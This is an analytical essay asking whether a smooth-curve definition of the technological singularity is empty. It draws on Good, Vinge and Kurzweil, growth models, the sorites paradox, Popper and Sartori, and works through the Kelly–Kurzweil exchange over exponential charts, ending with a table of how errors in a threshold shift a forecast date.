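# Whether a gradual singularity is an empty concept, and how to test it

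## What the singularity has meant, and the complaint about smooth curves

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, transforms human affairs. Some people who expect it describe it as one smooth curve of progress with no break. The complaint is that every generation has been on such a curve, so saying that we are in the singularity now seems to add nothing. A Victorian railway investor was on the same curve as a programmer is today, with slower change in the past and faster change to come.

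The strength of the complaint depends on what "singularity" means, and people have used the word in quite different ways. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) deliberately define it broadly, as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization". An event has a date, and people can check afterwards whether it happened, but a phase may have no identifiable beginning or end.

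### Three older meanings

The oldest idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good and predates the use of the word "singularity" for it. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion. It is a claim about a cause, machines improving the design of machines, and it leaves open the shape of the resulting curve. Each round of improvement might take less time than the last,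 or the gains might shrink as the easy improvements run out.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more interested in what people would be able to foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argued largely by analogy that such minds would stand to us roughly as we stand to other animals, which are poor at predicting what humans will do. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the difficulty first, because their work required them to extrapolate and their extrapolations kept ending in the unknowable. Besides artificial intelligence, he considered the possibilities that computer networks might "wake up", that people might merge closely with their computers, or that biologists might improve the human brain.

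The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with a version based on rates of growth. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimates that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade, and that the power of information technology doubles about every year. If the ten-year doubling continues, he calculates, the twenty-first century will contain about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (A continuous doubling every ten years gives closer to fifteen thousand, but the difference doesn't affect his point.) He says explicitly that the curve has no mathematical break ("no discontinuity, no rupture") and that growth rates stay finite. It only appears to break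 to people whose own minds have not sped up along with the technology. The complaint about smooth curves applies most directly to Kurzweil's meaning, and the writer Kevin Kelly has pressed it against him.

These claims are different, and one can be true while another is false. They are easy to treat as a single idea, and Vinge and Kurzweil have encouraged this. Vinge quotes Good at length and adopts his idea of a runaway, and Kurzweil includes machines that redesign themselves among the principles of his singularity.

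Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted singularity talk into schools that match these meanings: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). He argued that the modest forms of these claims support one another but the strong forms contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster predicts the state of technology in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles about every eighteen months, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. The forecast assumes that people can predict what such minds will bring about, which the strong version of Vinge's view denies. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace. On the strong explosion view, progress will speed up because the research will run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

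History has already pulled two of the claims apart. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. Computing power, meanwhile, went on doubling. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, counts about 33 doublings over roughly fifty years, close to a ten-billion-fold increase. Someone could therefore have been right about the exponential and wrong about the explosion, at least about its date. (The missed date does not refute Good's mechanism. He gave only a probability, and the machine that was to start the process never arrived.)

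Vinge and Kurzweil both quote a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, and their readings of it show how they differ. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled that in the 1950s von Neumann spoke of ever faster technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Kurzweil takes these words to describe exponential growth. Vinge comments that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind, but without superhuman intelligence Vinge would expect only a glut of technical riches. So in Vinge's sense, ordinary technology could grow smoothly and exponentially for another century without a singularity. Kurzweil also thinks that people today can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, though he admits finding this difficult, so his singularity is much less opaque than Vinge's meaning requires.

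### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time is constant. Felten uses the example of a bank account that earns 1 percent a year, where the balance takes about seventy years to double whether it holds ten dollars or ten million. If x is the quantity and k is a constant, the speed of growth is dx/dt = kx. An exponential eventually passes every finite level, but its value on any given date is finite.

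In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, the doublings take 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 years and so on, and the infinite series adds up to exactly 100 years. The equation is dx/dt = kx^(1+a), where a > 0.

Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling L, tracing an S-shaped curve. Its equation is dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L). Kurzweil tells a parable about a lake owner who sees lily pads on less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. While he is away, the pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Kurzweil uses the story to warn about exponential growth, but the pads cannot cover more than the whole lake, so their growth must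 eventually level off.

The table follows an invented quantity that starts at 1 in every column.

| Year | Exponential: doubles every 10 years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the last | Logistic: ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 29 | 14 |
| 60 | 64 | 415 | 39 |
| 80 | 256 | about 39,700 | 72 |
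| 100 | 1,024 | no finite value | 91 |

An observer with a measurement error of 10 percent could not tell the columns apart at year 20, though the differences are unmistakable by year 60. The early rows alone therefore give an observer very little basis for choosing among three quite different futures.

The hyperbolic column needs no exotic assumption, since its exponent, 1 + a, is about 1.15, compared with exactly 1 for the exponential. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found similarly that in a range of growth models, even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Returns are increasing here when each addition to the stock of technology makes further additions more than proportionally easier.

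A literal singularity would need a doubling time that shrinks to zero, and Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect one. He adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this last point in a comment under the post. He wrote that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than that. Population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, which cut the doubling time from about seventy thousand years to about seventy. Like Felten, Christiano did not expect growth rates to keep rising forever, so they disagree mainly about the past.

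A curve can have shrinking doubling times without being a hyperbola. For computing, Kurzweil claims "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. The doubling times in such a curve shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, much as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does, and the curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil can therefore claim faster-than-exponential growth and still be right that his growth rates remain finite.

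The logistic curve has its own special point halfway to the ceiling, around year 66 in the table, where growth is fastest before it starts to slow. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a futurist movement, defined the singularity as this point, the time when technology develops fastest. Yudkowsky was unimpressed and asked what would make such a moment interesting apart from the definition, and what would follow from it.

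### Jumps, kinks, poles and threshold crossings

There are four things a curve can do that might deserve a name. A bath is enough to illustrate three of them.

A *jump* is a sudden change in a quantity that is large compared with its past rate of progress. If a tap is filling a bath at one centimetre a minute and someone gets in, the water might rise ten centimetres in two seconds, as much as the tap would add in ten minutes. The water still passes through every height on the way, so a jump does not require a mathematical discontinuity.

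A *kink* is a change in the rate of growth without a jump in the value. If someone opens the tap further, the water level doesn't jump, but from then on it rises faster, at two centimetres a minute. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the relevant rate is the percentage rate, or equivalently the doubling time. An exponential curve keeps getting steeper on an ordinary graph, but it has no kink because its doubling time is constant. Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", which he describes as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, is therefore not a kink.

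A *pole* is the finite date at which a hyperbolic formula goes to infinity. In a simple model of a ball dropped on a hard floor, each bounce lasts a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, say nine-tenths. If the first bounce takes one second, all the bounces together take ten, and the number of bounces per second climbs towards infinity as the tenth second approaches. A real ball rattles briefly and lies still, because something the formula leaves out takes over before then. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics of this kind. Kurzweil illustrates it with y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, and then explains that his own curve does not do this.

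A *threshold crossing* is the moment a quantity, however smoothly it moves, passes a level set by something outside the curve. For example, bathwater rising at a steady centimetre a minute overflows once it reaches the rim, though there is no jump, kink or pole in its rise. The bath's maker set the height of the rim independently of the tap, and anyone could have measured it beforehand.

The older meanings involve different items on this list. Vinge's singularity begins when machines cross the threshold of human intelligence, though intelligence is hard to measure. Good's feedback loop might appear as a kink when machines take over the design work, or as something close to a pole if each round of design is enough shorter than the last. Kurzweil rules out any rupture, but he attaches thresholds to his curve. For example, he expects that by the end of the 2020s computers will pass the Turing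 test, in which a machine has to show intelligence that people cannot distinguish from a human's.

Two of the seven cases below, Kurzweil's (with Kelly's reply) and that of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, define the singularity by a smooth curve. The other five tie it to something that could fail to happen: a curve reaching infinity on a specific date, a change in economic growth, a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, machines speeding up their own development, or prediction breaking down.

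## When a loose definition says nothing

The complaint about smooth-curve definitions combines a claim about history with a claim about what makes a word useful. In steps, it looks like this:

1. On the smooth-curve definition, a period belongs to the singularity if technology is advancing along a smooth, accelerating curve at the time.
2. In every period of history, technology has been advancing along such a curve.
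3. A label that fits every period tells us nothing about any one of them.
4. Therefore, saying that we are now in the singularity tells us nothing about the present.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the definition has to reject at least one of them.

Premise 1 is fair only to people who define the singularity as a smooth curve. Someone who says that the singularity will be gradual may mean only that it will arrive without a sudden jump. Adulthood also arrives gradually, but nobody defines an adult as a person who is gradually changing, since toddlers would then count as adults. Kurzweil also says that technology will transform human life irreversibly, and if that claim adds anything to the smooth curve, premise 1 leaves out part of his view.

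Premise 2 is false as it stands. Greek speakers stopped writing after the Mycenaean palaces collapsed around 1200 BC, and their descendants only started again about four centuries later, with a new alphabet. Someone defending the smooth curve could reply that ironworking spread during those centuries, or that the dip disappears from a graph drawn in steps of a thousand years. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on choosing the measure or the scale after looking at the data. With that much freedom, people can draw a smooth curve through almost any past, and premise 2 becomes true whatever happened. The complaint is therefore stronger against more flexible definitions.

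Premise 3 is a claim about language. It is easy to accept for the wrong reason, because a definition that excludes nothing can look a lot like one that is only unclear about borderline cases.

### Gradual, vague and empty

Adulthood is gradual, because children grow up without any sudden change. The word "adult" is also vague in ordinary speech, since people can disagree about whether a particular nineteen-year-old is one. But it isn't empty, because no three-year-old is an adult. The complaint about the singularity holds only if the concept is empty, and showing that it is gradual or vague doesn't prove that.

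The sorites paradox is the classic argument that a concept fails if it has no sharp boundary. Philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC, and its name comes from the Greek word for "heap". One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. After enough steps, a million grains don't make a heap either. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, taking one away can't change that, and eventually a single grain is a heap. A dieter runs into the same problem by thinking, correctly each time, that one more chocolate makes no difference.

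Most philosophers who study vagueness conclude that the sorites argument has a defect, partly because people use words like "heap" and "bald" successfully all the time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sorites Paradox*, 1997). They disagree about where the defect is. Epistemicists think "bald" has a sharp border that nobody can locate, so one of the argument's steps is false. Supervaluationists think there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives Picasso as a clear case of baldness and the Count of Monte Cristo as a clear non-case. Picasso is bald and the Count isn't, wherever we reasonably draw the line. But any such line makes one hair decisive at some point, so the rule that one hair never matters is false.

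On either account, we can still call Picasso bald without knowing how many hairs it takes to stop being bald. When people need a sharp line, they can add one, as the law does when it makes someone an adult on their eighteenth birthday, even though the person doesn't change abruptly that day.

Suppose everyone agreed that 1850 was not part of the singularity and that a future year in which machines did all scientific research would be. They might still be unable to name the first year that counted. The word "singularity" would then be vague in the way "bald" is, but it could still be useful.

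Someone who overlooks this could make a bad version of the complaint. They would step back one year at a time from today's programmer, find no sharp break, and conclude that the Victorian railway investor was in the singularity too. This is the heap argument run backwards. The version in premises doesn't need those steps, because the definition fits 1850 when applied to it directly.

The sorites paradox provides a rough test for emptiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paradox requires a term that is true at one end of a series and false at the other. A definition of the singularity that fits every decade is never false, so it fails the test. If people can trace a series from a clear case back to a clear non-case and argue about where the singularity starts, their definition excludes something.

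An empty definition can be perfectly precise. Charles Sanders Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, called a proposition vague when it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker would have regarded certain possible situations as "excluded or allowed". An empty proposition leaves no such uncertainty, because it allows everything. For example, "older today than yesterday" has no borderline cases, because it is true of every living person every day.

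A popular form of the complaint mixes the two faults, though a loosely defined prediction can still be proved wrong. People have no exact definition of "bald", but a forecast that a certain man will be bald by forty is plainly wrong if he turns forty with a thick head of hair. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the writer Freddie deBoer objects that nobody has given clear criteria for when runaway AI is happening, and concludes that what people can't define can't be falsifiable. He does have a point about forecasters who leave their criteria open, since they can change them once they know the result. But the fault then is changing the criteria, and forecasters could avoid it by writing down beforehand some outcomes that would clearly prove them wrong.

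### What a claim rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper's account of science helps explain why excluding things matters. Popper (1957), in *Philosophy of Science*, asked how to tell a genuinely empirical method from one that appeals to observation but still falls short of scientific standards. His answer was falsifiability, which requires a scientific theory to rule out some possible observation. He also used this idea to measure content, so that a statement has more content the more it rules out.

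The forecast "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" rules out nothing, so it is useless for planning. "It will rain tomorrow" rules out a dry day. "It will rain between two and three tomorrow" also rules out a day when the rain comes only at five, so it is more informative but more likely to be wrong. Similarly, "technology will keep improving" rules out very little, while "computers will double in power every eighteen months until 2040" rules out many possible futures.

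The encyclopedia article *Falsifiability* explains that a claim is falsifiable if an observation could logically contradict it. So a claim about 2040 can be falsifiable now, even though people will have to wait to check it. A definition isn't true or false on its own, so the falsifiable claim has to be that a particular period meets the definition.

A forecast without a deadline, such as "There will be a singularity some day," can never be proved wrong, because a believer can always wait longer. But if "singularity" means machines that far surpass every human, the forecast still has content, because there clearly wasn't a singularity in 1850. Adding "by 2060" would give observers a date on which to check it.

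We can use information theory to measure how much we learn from a label, in bits. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Suppose a label fits *k* of the last 200 decades, from the 30s AD to the 2020s. If we know nothing else about a decade, learning that the label fits it gives us log₂(200/*k*) bits.

| Decades that the label fits, out of 200 | Bits we get from learning that it fits this one |
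|---|---|
| 200 | 0 |
| 199 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 20 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 7.6 |

If a label fits all 200 decades, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so we learn nothing by applying the label to our own decade. A label that fits only two decades has a ratio of 100, and log₂(100) is about 6.6, so we learn slightly more than we would from six yes-or-no questions with equally likely answers.

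A definition that excludes one decade is hardly more informative than one that excludes none if we learn only that the label fits, which gives us 0.007 bits. Learning that the label doesn't fit would give us 7.6 bits, because it would identify the one excluded decade. Similarly, a smooth-curve definition that excluded only a single dark age would be informative about the dark age but almost useless about the present.

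A definition's score in bits doesn't measure its importance. "The first decade of a millennium" fits two of the 200 decades, the 1000s and the 2000s, so it scores 6.6 bits despite having little historical significance. A useful definition has to exclude something, but people also need a reason to care about what it includes. The score also depends on which decades are counted. If only the last 20 are counted, a label that fits two of them scores 3.3 bits.

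### How a word gains cases and loses content

The political scientist Giovanni Sartori studied how words become this loose. In the 1960s, his colleagues were starting to compare governments all over the world, using terms developed in Europe and North America. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, complained that they made these terms fit the new cases by letting their meanings become vague. He called this "conceptual stretching".

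His account uses two terms from logic. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing needs in order to count. A speaker can honestly make a word cover more things by openly dropping some of those properties. "Civil service" applies only to societies with a formal state. "Administration" requires less, and "staff" requires less still, so it covers many more societies. The remaining requirements are as exact as before. Mair (2008) describes this as lightening a concept so that it can travel farther. A speaker who stretches a concept instead adds cases without saying which property was dropped.

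Sartori called the loosest concepts "concepts without negation", because their users never say what falls outside them. His example was the group theory of politics, whose followers analysed political life as the activity of groups but never said what doesn't count as a group. They still did plenty of useful research in the 1950s. Sartori thought this was because they were working with ordinary, concrete ideas of particular groups and got no help from the theory's all-embracing one. He wrote that a concept with no boundary "always applies by definition", so there is no way to find out whether it applies to the real world.

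Vinge's singularity originally required both smarter-than-human minds and a future that people can't foresee. Someone could openly drop the second requirement, and the definition would cover more possible futures while still excluding 1850. Applying "singularity" to any period of accelerating technology, while still expecting listeners to infer upheaval from the word, stretches the concept. This is a serious risk with smooth-curve definitions because the word suggests something much more dramatic than a smooth curve.

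A defender might answer that the singularity is a matter of degree, so that the 1850s were slightly in it and the 2020s are further in. AcaWiki's summary of Sartori's *Comparing and Miscomparing* (1991) lists "degreeism", or putting everything on a continuous scale with arbitrary cut-off points, among the misuses of comparison he found. He had already pointed out in his earlier paper that "how much?" always means "how much of *what*?" If the scale measures how quickly a research result becomes a product, the claim that the 2020s are further along has content because it could be false, but a scale of "how much singularity" doesn't specify what to measure.

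### Does a word need a contrast?

Premise 3 resembles an argument popular among the "ordinary language" philosophers of the mid-twentieth century, who tried to clear up philosophical problems by looking at how people normally use words. They held that a term needs something it doesn't apply to. J. L. Austin, for example, argued that there is no point in claiming that we only see things indirectly, because if no seeing could count as direct, we would no longer know what "indirectly" ruled out.

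Ernest Gellner, in *Words and Things*, his hostile book about these philosophers, called this the contrast theory of meaning and treated it as a fallacy. He objected, among other things, that the theory undermines itself. If every term needs a contrast, then "contrast" needs one too, so language should sometimes work without one. A philosophy forum contributor, cherryorchard (2024), answers this well in *The 'Contrast Theory of Meaning'*. The claim that cars are for moving people around doesn't require some cars to have a different purpose. The word "car" needs only things that aren't cars. Likewise, a theory about how words work needs only things that aren't words, such as pictures.

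Gellner also argued that an established contrast can hide a mistake. He wrote that the contrast between good and bad witches is worth ignoring in order to deny that either kind exists. A believer in smooth progress could similarly argue that it is a mistake to divide history into revolutionary and ordinary periods, because history has been one continuous acceleration. This is a serious thesis about history, but its natural conclusion is that no period is special, so the term "singularity", which suggests a special period, doesn't fit it well.

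Gellner's most useful objection here is a joke he took from the philosopher George Santayana. Very poor Spanish peasants eat nothing but lentils, so their diet provides no contrast to lentils, and therefore they eat nothing at all. Gellner conceded that this is nonsense, and cherryorchard thought it a weak objection, but it shows what is wrong with demanding an *actual* contrast. Saying that a family eats only lentils is informative because they could have eaten something else, such as bread.

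"Everything is physical" works the same way. If it is true, nothing non-physical exists or ever has. It is still a bold claim, because it rules out ghosts and immaterial souls, which could have existed. So the contrast argument is too strict in requiring an actual exception, because a term needs only a possible one.

So premise 3 needs a repair. A label that would fit any period, whatever happened in it, is uninformative, but one that just happens to fit every period may still be part of an interesting claim about all of them. "Progress has always been exponential" is such a claim, if the person making it says what to measure. A few centuries of stagnation would refute it, and some people would say that history already refutes it.

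Suppose we accept the general claim that progress always follows an exponential, and someone then adds, "so we are now in the singularity", meaning only that the present is on the exponential too. We learn nothing new from this, however bold the general claim was. Similarly, if we already know that some peasants eat only lentils, we learn nothing from hearing that they are having lentils on Tuesday. The statement about the present could still inform someone who thought that progress had stopped.

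The complaint therefore applies only to giving our own time a special name, which adds nothing to the thesis that history follows a smooth curve. That thesis can be true or false, and it is worth arguing about.

### The argument for dropping the word

A more radical argument is that people should give up the concept of a technological singularity. It is directed against the claims that a singularity is likely soon and that people should act now to make sure it does good, or at least no harm. The argument is a trilemma in which the concept must be literal, metaphorical or nonsensical, and each option is unwelcome.

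Taken literally, a singularity is a pole, a point where a formula's value grows without limit, as in the formula for the bouncing ball. A rough formula for water going down a plughole also has a pole at the centre, because it makes the water's speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. Real water never reaches infinite speed. If we choose this option in the trilemma, a technological singularity is just as unlikely to occur in nature.

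The philosopher David Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, accepts that a burst of machine intelligence might not be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but thinks it would be similar enough for the name to be reasonable. The trilemma doesn't allow this middle position, because if nothing actually reaches infinity, the word is a metaphor.

As a metaphor, "the singularity" refers to some great technological upheaval, and the main argument for expecting one is that technology has been accelerating. But the data so far fit a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, just as well. Defenders of the trilemma add that natural growth always levels off, which would make the upheaval unlikely as well as unproven.

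On this view, if the concept is neither literal nor metaphorical, it is nonsense. Claims that use it are then meaningless and unfalsifiable, which makes them pseudoscience by Popper's standard. Inventing a better meaning, as the economist Robin Hanson is said to do, is too much like Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who makes words mean whatever he likes. A plain phrase such as "paradigm shift" would work without confusing anyone, so researchers should stop looking for the right definition and work on real problems. Someone who accepts this argument can still think that machines might become smarter than people and that societies should prepare for powerful AI.

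The best reply is that a concept can be worth keeping even if the thing it describes is unlikely or unproven. Nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, but the concept is useful, partly because patent examiners can use it to describe what they are rejecting. Physicists still use the concept of a black hole, though they doubt that matter at the centre of one reaches infinite density.

The metaphorical reading isn't meaningless, because people could refute it by waiting a few decades. Exponential and logistic growth lead to different futures, so we can tell them apart by later observation, as in the earlier table of invented growth curves. Objecting that growth must level off eventually doesn't help much, because the effect depends on how high the ceiling is. Machines whose abilities levelled off at a thousand times our own would still have transformed human affairs.

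That leaves little support for calling the concept nonsensical except the lack of an agreed definition, and the sensible response to a word with several meanings is to say which one we intend. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, reports that in the academic literature, the concept means a hypothetical scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable. If AI became powerful but stayed under control, that would count against a forecast of this scenario. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a partial defence against recent criticism by philosophers, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It still treats as credible the claim that AI systems improving themselves could, within a short time, change in ways that matter for safety, which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

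It doesn't need the word "singularity" either, which gives some force to the argument for dropping the concept. If every good definition has a plainer name, people might communicate better by using those names. But that is a reason to change the vocabulary, which wouldn't affect whether the claims are true.

Some critics object instead that singularity talk wastes attention. Ugar (2025), in *On the "bullshit" of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, argues that it distracts ethicists from present problems such as biased algorithms, and that the imagined technologies aren't feasible in the near future. These objections don't imply that the concept is empty. If Ugar is right about feasibility, the people who predict these technologies soon have made a definite claim that is wrong.

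### Four questions for any definition

Some definitions of the singularity exclude a great deal and others almost nothing, so arguing about the word in general won't get much further. The following four questions are a way to tell these definitions apart. They test only whether a definition has content. A definition can pass all four and still be unimportant, as "the first decade of a millennium" does.

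1. Which past period fails to qualify? A definition that fits the 1850s as well as the 2020s can't tell us how the two differ. This is the cheapest check, because the past has already happened and people can look it up.

2. What future observation would count against it? "Everything is physical" has no known exception and still says a lot, so a definition with no past exceptions deserves a second chance. The answer should come with a date. Otherwise a believer can always say that the singularity is merely late.

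3. Did its author fix the measure and the level in advance? Someone who chooses the measure afterwards can switch from writing to ironworking whenever the curve dips. Someone who chooses the level afterwards can always announce that we have just passed it, or that we are nearly there.

4. Does the verdict survive a change of scale? Bathwater reaches the rim at the same moment whether we measure it in centimetres or inches, and whether or not we plot it on a logarithmic axis. But the place where a curve "starts to look steep" can move when someone redraws the graph, and a dark age can vanish when someone plots millennia instead of centuries. If the singularity moves or vanishes in the same way, it was a feature of the graph.

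## Kevin Kelly and Ray Kurzweil on exponential curves

Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil puts two billion years between the origin of life and the next milestone, complex cells, but only 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

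The blogger Kevin Drum (2005), who already agreed that intelligent machines were coming, noticed in *The Singularity* that the line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended it to the previous month and found that inventions as important as the computer should now be arriving about a week apart. He wrote that the singularity should therefore be imminent, not forty years away.

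Kevin Kelly turned this into a general argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium, his online book in progress. Drum's longer line seemed to put the singularity at the present day. Kelly thought that a chart drawn on almost any earlier day would have seemed to put it at that day too. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the example works with anyone alive in 1800.) The same would have been true when radio was new, or when the first cities appeared.

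Kelly argued that ordinary axes don't help, because an exponential plotted on them looks flat for a long stretch and then vertical at the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. He illustrated this with drawings by Philip Winston. In the first, the curve turns vertical thirty years from now. When Winston extends the same curve by ten years, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve turns vertical further to the right. Kelly concluded that the singularity always has been and always will be near, and is therefore "meaningless".

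### Why an exponential has no knee

Kelly's central point has a short proof. Suppose a quantity at time *t* is e^(kt). After a further time *s* it is

e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt).

The factor e^(ks) doesn't depend on *t*, so moving *s* years along the curve multiplies every height by the same number. Relabelling the vertical axis undoes this.

Suppose a chart covers the hundred years ending in year *T* and is scaled so that the last value just reaches the top. The height of the curve *u* years before the end, as a fraction of the full height, is e^(k(T−u))/e^(kT) = e^(−ku), which does not depend on *T*. If the quantity doubles every ten years, the curve is at half its full height ten years before the end, a quarter twenty years before, and about 3 percent fifty years before, whether the chart ends in 1800 or 2006.

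The "knee", where the curve seems to turn upwards, therefore depends on how the graph is drawn. If we define it as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, it is always 3.3 doubling times before the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. If we define it as the point where the drawn line bends most sharply, it is where the line climbs at about 35 degrees, but printing the graph twice as tall moves that point one doubling time earlier.

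The physicist Theodore Modis made the same objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a journal review of Kurzweil's book. He plotted one exponential on four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 on the first to time 7 on the last. He could define a knee only as a level that most observers consider high, which he called a source of bias.

Kurzweil now places the knee of the curve later than he once did. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach it. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he says that we entered the sharply steepening part of the curve in the early 2020s. By his count, the computing power that a dollar buys grew about 11,200-fold between the two books. On a graph 25 centimetres high, scaled to the later value, the 2005 value sits about a fiftieth of a millimetre above the axis, so the old knee is now part of the flat stretch, as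 in Winston's drawings.

Kelly's proof requires a constant doubling time. If doublings took longer in the eighteenth century than they do now, someone in 1800 charting the previous hundred years would have drawn a gentler curve than ours. To get the same curve, they would have had to chart a longer period as well as relabel the vertical axis. Kurzweil believes doubling times have been shrinking, at least for computing. If the growth rate has risen, Kelly's claim about Franklin is only roughly right, though his point about exponentials still holds exactly.

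### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Drum by email in 2005 and Kelly at greater length the following May. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) concedes that exponential growth is smooth and continuous, that an exponential looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He denies that any of this makes the singularity meaningless.

His sharpest objection is to Drum's extended line, which he calls "utterly invalid". He says a straight line can be extended when only the vertical axis is logarithmic and time runs along an ordinary axis. On such a chart, each centimetre covers the same number of years, and an exponential appears as a straight line. Even then, the forecaster has to check that the technology won't hit a ceiling. On the "Countdown" chart, equal steps along the bottom run from a hundred years ago to ten, from ten to one,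 and from one year to about five weeks, so the axis never reaches the present or the future.

Kurzweil is right that nobody can read a future date off such a chart, but Drum extended the line over thirty years that had already passed. The line implied a very large number of major inventions in those years, and that didn't happen. This was a fair test, and the line failed it. Kurzweil's fallback is that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. That claim is modest and reasonable, but it doesn't fit a chart called a countdown, which implies a future event.

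The chart is also weaker evidence for past acceleration than it looks. A milestone from thirty years ago can't have taken forty years to be followed by the next one, because the next one would still be in the future. The gap can never exceed the time since the milestone, so every point has to lie on or below a diagonal line that ends at the present, whenever someone draws the chart. How close the points come to the diagonal depends on which events people choose to list, and people tend to know recent history in more detail. (A straight line on these axes isn't exponential growth in any case; where the gap stays near half the time since the milestone, as it does for the personal computer, the pattern is closer to a hyperbola.)

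Kurzweil answers the worry about selection by combining fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, which show much the same trend. Modis, who had collected the lists, was less impressed with them. One consisted of his own guesses. Another had come without dates, so he added them himself. A third was from an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole period with dates. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

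Kurzweil's best answer is that smooth growth becomes explosive in its effects "once the curve reaches transformative levels". He describes the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, growing from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, then to 40,000 and 80,000, while only a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million, and this growth changed the world, although the two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot.

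This is correct and an important reply to Kelly. Equal doublings can have very unequal effects because the things they affect don't double too. With about six billion people in the world, 80,000 nodes is one for every 75,000 people, and 80 million is one for every 75. The later doublings matter more because of the number of people, which isn't part of the network's growth curve.

But Kurzweil doesn't say which levels are transformative. If he means only "much higher than we are used to", then the level depends on when the observer lives, just as the knee of the curve does. By that standard, Franklin could have called the printing presses of 1800 transformative.

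### A level fixed from outside

A smooth curve can support a definite claim if someone names a level that doesn't depend on our current position on the curve. Suppose a quantity is now 1, doubles every year, and will have some important effect when it reaches 1,000. It gets there in log₂(1,000) years, or almost exactly ten. If the effect really comes at 10,000, the quantity takes 13.3 years to get there. The tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 years, because a tenfold increase takes log₂(10) doublings from any starting point.

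The date is therefore uncertain, but the claim isn't empty. If the quantity passes 10,000 and nothing happens, the person who named that level was wrong, and redrawing the graph wouldn't change that.

How far a mistake moves the date depends on the doubling time:

| Error in the level | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1 year | 1.3 years | 10 years |
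| Factor of 10 | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 33 years |
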